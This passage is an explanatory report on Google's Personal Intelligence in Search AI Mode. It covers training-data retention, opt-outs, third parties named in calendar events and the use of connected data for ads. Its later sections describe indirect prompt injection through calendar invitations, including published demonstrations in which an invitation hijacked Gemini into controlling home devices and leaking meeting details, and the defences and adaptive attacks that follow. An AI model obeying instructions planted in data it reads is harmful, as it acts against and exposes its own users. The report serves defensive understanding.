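Disconnecting an entry from an account should keep the reviewer from seeing whose account it came from, but it doesn't remove names from the text. Google relies on filters to do that. According to Google's *Find & manage Search Services History*, they remove "a broad range" of identifying or sensitive details. A filter might turn the clinic entry into "appointment with [name], 3 pm". It might also miss an entry like "Drop off casserole at the blue house next to the church", which has no name or number but could identify a household to someone who lives nearby.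 Google's help pages don't give an error rate for the filters.

### Why disconnecting an app doesn't delete the data

Search Services History can include AI Mode's answers and "data from apps you connect to Search services". After AI Mode uses the clinic entry, the entry may therefore be in both Google Calendar and the user's Search Services History, and removing it from one doesn't remove it from the other.

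| Step | What it does | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Delete the event | Removes it from Calendar | Any copy in Search history or training data |
| Disconnect the app | Stops Search services from fetching more data | The event, saved history and training data |
| Delete Search Services History | Removes saved activity and keeps it out of future training sets | The event, and anything Google has already selected for training |
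| Turn history off | Stops Google from saving new activity or, with exceptions, training on it | Past history, unless the user deletes it too |

Google keeps training data for up to four years. It first disconnects the data from the user's account, which protects the user if someone else reads it. But because nothing then links the training copy to the user's history, deleting the history doesn't delete the copy. If Google selected the clinic exchange for training in December 2026, it could keep a copy until December 2030, even if the user deleted the event and the conversation the following week.

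Users can have Google automatically delete their history after three, 18 or 36 months (Euronews, 2026). Choosing three months shortens the time that exchanges are available for training, but it doesn't withdraw any that Google selected for training before they were deleted.

A vague event title also protects the user's privacy. "Appointment, 3 pm" still shows that the user is busy but reveals very little to a reviewer. The user loses some help from AI Mode, because the title doesn't show whether the appointment is lunch or surgery.

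### The training control announced on 30 November

Google's *We're rolling out a new model training control for Search Services History* (2026) announced a setting that lets users opt out of training while keeping their history, so they can still return to old AI Mode conversations. Until recently, users had to stop saving history to keep their Search activity out of training.

The setting is a checkbox labelled "Allow model training with your Search Services History". Unchecking it keeps a user's future history out of generative AI training, unless the user submits feedback or Google needs the data for safety purposes. *Google's staged rollout of an AI training checkbox for Search Services History* (anoni.net community, 2026) bases this account on Google's help page as of 6 December.

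Feedback is an exception to the opt-out, so a user who gives a bad answer a thumbs down may be letting Google train on that exchange. If the answer mentions something private, correcting AI Mode in a follow-up message may be a better choice.

Unchecking the box doesn't affect history that Google saved while the box was checked. The user has to delete that history separately. In the history timeline, Google marks items with "This activity is eligible for model training", so the user can find and delete them before Google selects them for training.

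Many people don't have the checkbox yet. McNeal (2026), in *Google Search will let you opt out of AI training*, reports that Google will release it worldwide over the coming months, but Google has given no dates for individual countries. Until the checkbox appears, a user who wants to opt out has to turn history off.

Google hasn't said explicitly whether the checkbox covers data from connected apps. It probably does, because the checkbox applies to Search Services History, and Google lists connected-app data as part of that history. If so, a user could connect Calendar and keep future appointments out of training by unchecking the box. But in April, Google advised people who didn't want it to train on connected data to leave the apps unconnected, and no update has turned up. Google should state the answer on the page where people connect their apps.

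Opting out of training may not stop human review. Google can still use history to respond to feedback, fix faults and keep its services safe, and it lists the last two among its reasons for reviewing connected-app data. A separate checkbox, off by default, controls whether reviewers can see users' saved images and audio. The help page describes no such setting for text.

The Gemini app has its own controls, so a user who connects Calendar to both Search and the Gemini app and does not want Google to train on that data has to change the settings in both. According to Google's *About personalization with Connected Apps*, the Gemini app's Keep Activity setting determines whether Google trains on activity in the app, including data from connected apps.

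### People named in an event

If AI Mode uses the clinic entry, Google processes information about Dana's health because someone else turned on a feature, even though Dana didn't connect anything. Many events also include guests' email addresses, and some include a home address or a child's name.

Google asks only the account holder for permission. Its April page doesn't describe any notice to guests or way for them to opt out. Dana could decline Personal Intelligence on her own account, but that wouldn't affect the copy of the event in her partner's calendar. She also can't see her partner's settings or delete anything from her partner's Search history.

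People often share information about each other, and it would be unreasonable to expect them to get written permission before writing a name in a diary. Google already held Dana's name because the event was in Google Calendar. Under its privacy policy, the information Google may collect includes the people with whom a user communicates or shares content. From this point of view, the connection just makes it easier for users to look up their own plans.

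That argument works well for fetching the entry to answer the user's question. It is much weaker for training and human review, because those uses benefit Google and its other users, and Dana gets nothing in return for the risk. A friend who invites her to dinner is unlikely to have thought about this.

Google writes that the Gemini app uses connected data to create insights about users, their relationships and the "people in your world". The data can include contacts' phone numbers, addresses and birthdays. Google hasn't described AI Mode in those terms, but it plans to let the two products share context.

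The problem is more serious for someone who uses a personal account for work. A self-employed therapist's calendar might list clients' names beside their weekly slots, and a single entry reveals that a particular person is in therapy. The therapist has a duty to keep that confidential and can't shift the decision to the client by saying nothing. Google's warning about confidential information applies here, and the therapist shouldn't connect the calendar.

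Google could reduce the privacy risk to guests without asking each of them for permission. AI Mode often needs only the number of people coming to recommend a restaurant. Google could replace each guest's name with "one guest" before saving the exchange, and fetch a name only when the user asks about that person. Google hasn't disclosed whether it does anything like this.

### Connected data and advertising

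Google's Nick Fox reportedly once answered "TBD" when asked whether Personal Intelligence would affect ads. The version of Google's privacy policy that took effect on 16 October 2026 is clearer on this.

Google had stated in the policy that it doesn't show personalised ads based on a user's content from Drive, Gmail or Photos. *Blink and you missed it* (Ghedin, 2026) compares the two versions and shows that Google added an exception for users who choose to share that content with another Google service where personalised ads can appear. A user who connects Gmail to Search makes such a choice.

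According to the anoni.net community's summary of Google's statement on the change, connecting apps is entirely opt-in and ads won't be based "directly" on the Gmail inbox or Photos library. Google's help page says Search may use summaries, excerpts and inferences from those sources to personalise a user's experience, and "that same info may be used to show you ads". Similarly, Google doesn't train on the inbox itself but can train on what Search takes from it.

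Google doesn't give advertisers access to a user's inbox or photos. It also doesn't show personalised ads based on sensitive categories such as health, religion, race or sexual orientation, so the clinic appointment shouldn't lead to ads for fertility treatment. A half marathon on Sunday could still lead to ads for running shoes, if Google applies the same policy to Calendar.

It is uncertain whether Google can use Calendar data for ads in the same way as data from Drive, Gmail and Photos. The sentence in the privacy policy names those three apps but not Calendar, so neither its promise nor the exception to that promise covers Calendar. Because Calendar data goes through the same feature, the safest assumption is that Google can use it in the same way until Google says otherwise.

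A calendar could affect ads even without personalised advertising. Google says ads relate to the query and the context of the response. If AI Mode recommends a restaurant because it is near a clinic where the user has an appointment, an ad for another restaurant nearby could match the text of that answer. The appointment would then have changed which ad the user saw, without the advertiser learning anything about the user.

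Users can disconnect their apps. Shah found that Google then warns that it can still use data it has already collected, including for ads, and recommends also deleting Search Services History. Shah also reports that Google doesn't use Gmail or Photos data from the Gemini app for ads. Ghedin reads the new policy more broadly and thinks content shared with Gemini could also be used to personalise ads. Shah's reading fits the policy better, because the new text allows Search to process such data for ads. When the Gemini app and AI Mode begin to share context, Google will need to explain which rule applies to a calendar entry that moves between them.

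The anoni.net community looked for responses from advocacy groups and data protection authorities and had found none by 1 November. Journalists were critical. Ghedin calls the wording vague and suspects this was deliberate. Sood points out that someone might be happy for Google to use a hotel booking to answer a question but not to choose ads. Shah doubts that most people would have agreed to the ad clause if Google had asked them.

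Google's reply that the feature is opt-in is persuasive for anyone who connected an app after 16 October and understood the policy. It is less so for people who connected Gmail between January and October, when the policy still ruled out this use, because Google changed what their choice meant after they had made it. A new prompt that made ads a separate choice would solve the problem with little effect on the feature, since AI Mode doesn't need ad data to recommend a restaurant.

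### Privacy law

Under the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), consent has to be specific and informed. If Google relied on consent to use data for answers, training and ads, a single switch for all three would be hard to defend. The GDPR also allows other grounds for using personal data, including a company's "legitimate interests", so Google might argue that it doesn't need separate consent for every use.

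Under the EU's Digital Markets Act, the largest technology companies, including Google's parent company, Alphabet, can't combine personal data from a service such as Google Search with data from their other services unless the user is given a specific choice and agrees. Connecting Calendar to Search combines data in this way, so Google would have to design the consent screen carefully if it brought the connection to Europe.

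European law would also give Dana a stronger position. The GDPR exempts a person's purely private activities, which would normally include keeping a family calendar, but the exemption doesn't cover the company that processes the data. Google would need its own legal basis for using information about her, whatever her partner had agreed to.

In July 2026 Singapore's data protection commission issued guidance for organisations that rely on consent to train generative AI on personal data. These organisations may not use a general notice, and the commission encourages them to offer an easy opt-out where practicable. Taiwan's law generally limits companies to using personal data for the purpose for which they collected it, and requires them to stop using it for marketing when the person objects.

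The anoni.net community describes these Asian rules but didn't examine how they would apply to Personal Intelligence. The rules are already relevant to Gmail, which people in Singapore and Taiwan can connect to Search. They will matter for Calendar only if Google lets people there connect it too.

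## Invitations written by other people

Dana's partner typed the entry in the fertility clinic example, but other entries come from invitations. Anyone who sends an invitation through Google Calendar chooses its title, place and description. Depending on the recipient's settings, the event can appear in their calendar before they have replied to the invitation or even read it.

Scammers already exploit calendar invitations. Google's *Our latest fraud and scams advisory* describes fake renewal notices in Calendar invitations, and meeting invitations from people posing as the police. Berkeley Lab, a US research laboratory, has warned its staff about fake events with titles about expiring passwords and unclaimed prizes. These scams work only if they fool a person, but when an AI system also reads the calendar, text in an invitation may be able to mislead it too.

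### Indirect prompt injection

Indirect prompt injection is an attack that hides instructions for an AI system in material the system will read, such as an email or an invitation. The user asks an innocent question and the attacker never takes part in the conversation, whereas in a direct prompt injection the user types the malicious text. Google's *Mitigating prompt injection attacks with a layered defense strategy* (2025) lists calendar invites among the places where attackers can hide such instructions.

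Ordinary invitations often contain instructions too, such as "Bring your passport" or "Reply by Friday". A model should pass these on to the user without acting on them. People do this easily because they know who wrote the invitation and whose requests they have to follow. A language model receives Google's instructions, the user's question and the invitation as one sequence of tokens, and predicts what should come next. Developers can train it to give priority to the user's request, but nothing built into the model separates instructions from information.

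In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, compares this with the older problem of SQL injection. In SQL injection, an attacker types database commands into an ordinary field on a web page, such as a box for a name. Programmers can prevent this by fixing in advance which part of a request is the command and which is data, so the database never runs the data as commands. Language models have no equivalent safeguard, and David C thinks there is a good chance they never will. The article calls a model an "inherently confusable deputy", meaning a system that an outsider can trick into misusing its powers.

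Shi, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections*, express the problem as a formula:

y = M(combine(x_user, d_priv, x_adv))

M is the model and y is its output. The input combines the user's request (x_user), private data (d_priv) and text from the attacker (x_adv). If a user asks, "Am I free on Saturday?", the private data could be Saturday's appointments and the attacker's text could be part of a stranger's invitation. The Google DeepMind researchers count an attack as successful if y contains a tool call that would send the private data to the attacker. The attacker doesn't know the private data in advance, so they need text that works for many users.

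### Two findings about the Gemini assistant

In August 2025, Ben Nassi of Tel Aviv University, Stav Cohen of the Technion and Or Yair of the security company SafeBreach showed that an invitation could make Gemini act against its user's wishes. According to WIRED's *Hackers Hijacked Google’s Gemini AI With a Poisoned Calendar Invite* (2025), Gemini turned off the lights in a Tel Aviv flat, opened its shutters and switched on the boiler. The researchers believe this was the first attack on a generative AI system to have physical consequences.

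The researchers demonstrated 14 attacks. Some deleted calendar events, started a video call or took email and meeting details. These were controlled demonstrations, and Google's Andy Wen told WIRED that no malicious hackers had exploited the flaws. The researchers had reported the flaws to Google in February 2025. Google introduced several fixes, and Wen said the research had sped up Google's release of other defences.

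Wen also said the researchers had changed Calendar's default setting for who can add invitations, which would mean fewer users were exposed. The researchers replied that some of the attacks had also worked through an email or a shared document. This matters for AI Mode because users can connect Gmail to it as well as Calendar.

In January 2026 the security company Miggo disclosed a flaw that could expose private meeting details. SiliconANGLE's *Indirect prompt injection in Google Gemini enabled unauthorized access to meeting data* (2026) reports that an outsider could send an invitation that changed what Gemini did when the user later asked a routine question about their schedule. In some companies' set-ups, the outsider could then see a summary of the user's private meetings. Gemini's reply looked normal, so the user had little reason to suspect anything. Google confirmed the flaw and has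 since added protections against it.

Miggo found this flaw after Google had strengthened Gemini in response to the 2025 demonstration. Those changes may well have stopped the attacks they were designed for, but Android Authority's *This Gemini Calendar trick turns a simple invite into a privacy nightmare* (2026) reports that Miggo's head of research, Liad Eliyahu, believes attackers could still manipulate Gemini's reasoning.

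### Whether the risk carries over to AI Mode

Both findings concerned the Gemini assistant, because AI Mode's Calendar connection didn't exist yet. No report of a similar attack on AI Mode had turned up by 5 December 2026. That is only weak evidence that AI Mode is safe, because researchers usually give a company time to fix a flaw before they publish. Nassi, Cohen and Yair waited about six months. Someone who found a flaw on the day the Calendar connection launched and waited as long would publish in January 2027.

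Later reports show that attackers could also reach Gemini by routes other than calendars. OECD's *Google Gemini AI Vulnerabilities Exposed Users to Data Theft Risks* (2025) summarises reports of flaws in three parts of Gemini, including one that personalises answers using searches. These flaws could have exposed users' saved information and location. *Hackers could use poisoned WhatsApp and Slack notifications* (Fadilpašić, June 2026) reports that prompt injection could also reach Gemini through Android phone notifications.

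An invitation could leak private data through AI Mode only if AI Mode read text that an outsider wrote, had access to private data, and could write or send something the outsider could see. Google's defences would also have to fail.

AI Mode very probably reads text written by outsiders. An attacker would have less to work with if AI Mode saw only the titles and times of events, but it also reads web pages and, if the user has connected Gmail, emails, both of which strangers can write.

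Personal Intelligence is designed to use private data, and each app the user connects gives it access to more. Schenck notes that Wallet, for example, adds information about spending. Fetching only what a question needs would limit the damage. If AI Mode retrieved only tonight's events to answer a question about dinner, next week's clinic visit wouldn't be in the model's input, although the model might still be able to search for it.

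It is much less clear whether AI Mode can send anything to an outsider. A leak would require AI Mode to create an event on a calendar the attacker can view, or to send the attacker an invitation. The Miggo leak depended on how some companies had set up their calendars, and Google has kept Personal Intelligence out of work accounts. A leak of that kind therefore looks less likely in AI Mode than it was in Gemini.

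Even if AI Mode only answers questions, a malicious invitation might lead it to give a false answer. In *The Google Calendar Setting That Could Put You at Risk*, Captain (2026) warns that an invitation could make Gemini recommend a scam website or a fake meeting link. A user might trust the link more in an answer from Google than in an email from a stranger.

### Google's defences

Google's 2025 account of its defences covers the Gemini app and Gemini in Workspace but doesn't mention Search. Venkatachary's January paper applies to Personal Intelligence more broadly, but its only statement about these defences is that Google has "done work to increase resistance to prompt injections". AI Mode uses Gemini models, so it should benefit from any training they have had to resist these attacks. It is not known whether AI Mode has the same filters and confirmation steps as the Gemini app.

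Google uses separate machine learning models, called classifiers, to look for malicious instructions in emails and files before Gemini uses them. Gemini then leaves out the suspicious items or declines to answer. It also removes suspicious links from its answers and can show the user a notice when it has blocked something. Google says Gmail blocks more than 99.9% of spam, phishing and malware, but that figure doesn't measure how well the classifiers detect prompt injection.

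A filter will miss some attacks because there are endless ways to phrase an instruction. It can also flag innocent text. When Google searched public web pages for prompt injections in 2026, many of the matches were research papers and articles about the subject. A filter could similarly flag an invitation to a seminar on AI security.

Google also trains Gemini to ignore instructions hidden in data, a method it calls model hardening. It uses an automated system to generate attacks, then trains the model to carry out the user's original request despite them. Google DeepMind's *Advancing Gemini's security safeguards* (2025) reports that this lowered the success rate of attacks on Gemini 2.5 without much effect on its performance on ordinary tasks, but adds that "no model is completely immune".

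How good a defence looks depends heavily on how researchers test it. A fixed set of attacks shows only whether the defence stops those attacks, but a real attacker can adjust after each failure. According to SecurityWeek, attacks that adapted to Gemini 2.0's defences had a higher success rate in 16 of 24 cases. Google tested the model without the extra protections in its products, so the results don't show how often an attack would succeed against a user.

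Shi and colleagues found that models that were better at following instructions were sometimes easier to attack, presumably because they also followed the attacker's instructions better. So Gemini 4 Hydrogen's reported improvement at following instructions doesn't show that AI Mode has become better at ignoring malicious invitations.

Because filters and training can both fail, limits on what the system can do are especially important. Google can require the user to confirm a risky action in Gemini, such as deleting calendar events. *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* (Gavish, 2026) describes further rules on which tools Gemini can use and in what combinations. Google can change these rules quickly when it learns of a new attack, without retraining a model.

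David C recommends this kind of limit and repeats a principle from a discussion between the programmers Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista. While a model is processing text from someone, it should have no more power than that person. A stranger can't edit the user's calendar, so AI Mode shouldn't be able to edit it on its own after reading a stranger's invitation.

The principle, if applied strictly, would block some useful requests, such as "Find the plumber's message and put the visit in my calendar". A confirmation step would allow these, as long as it showed the full event, including its description and guests. It would protect users less if they habitually approved everything.

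Gavish writes that indirect prompt injection is "not the kind of technical problem you 'solve' and move on". Google keeps a catalogue of known attacks, generates variations on them, and runs simulated attacks on Workspace apps with and without each defence. Gavish reports that attacks on Gemini now succeed less often but doesn't give the rates.

It is also hard to say how often criminals try this. In August 2025, Wen called real attacks "exceedingly rare". Google's later search of public web pages found pranks, attempts to influence search rankings and some malicious attacks. It couldn't have found attacks in calendars, because invitations aren't on the public web.

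### Settings for unwanted invitations

Users can reduce the amount of outside text in their calendars. Google's *Manage invitations in Calendar* describes three options under "Add invitations to my calendar":

| Option | What Calendar adds automatically |
|---|---|
| From everyone | Every invitation sent directly to the user's email address |
| Only if the sender is known | Invitations from the user's contacts, people in the same organisation and people the user has interacted with |
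| When I respond to the invitation in email | Nothing until the user responds |

Sources differ on which invitations Google Calendar adds by default. Berkeley Lab warned that Google adds invitations automatically, while Calendly's *How to allow Google Calendar invitations from unknown senders*, updated in September 2026, describes a default that adds them only if the user has dealt with the sender before. Google may have changed the default, or it may differ between accounts, so users should check their own setting. Changing the setting affects only future invitations, so users have to delete any suspicious events already in the calendar.

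Captain recommends the third option as the most secure. The second is more convenient, but a criminal who breaks into a friend's account can send invitations as a known sender. The second option can also reveal to senders that they aren't in the user's contacts.

Neither option keeps a stranger's text away from AI Mode entirely, because the user still gets the invitation by email when Calendar doesn't add it. If Gmail is connected, AI Mode may be able to read the text there. Someone who wants to rule this out has to disconnect both Calendar and Gmail from Search. Captain's instructions for disconnecting apps apply only to the Gemini app.

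York College of Pennsylvania's *Google Calendar invitation Phishing Threats* advises people not to accept or decline a suspicious invitation, because any response shows the sender that the address is in use. They should report it as spam and then delete it. If AI Mode mentions a meeting the user doesn't recognise, the user should open the event and check who sent it before following any link in the answer.
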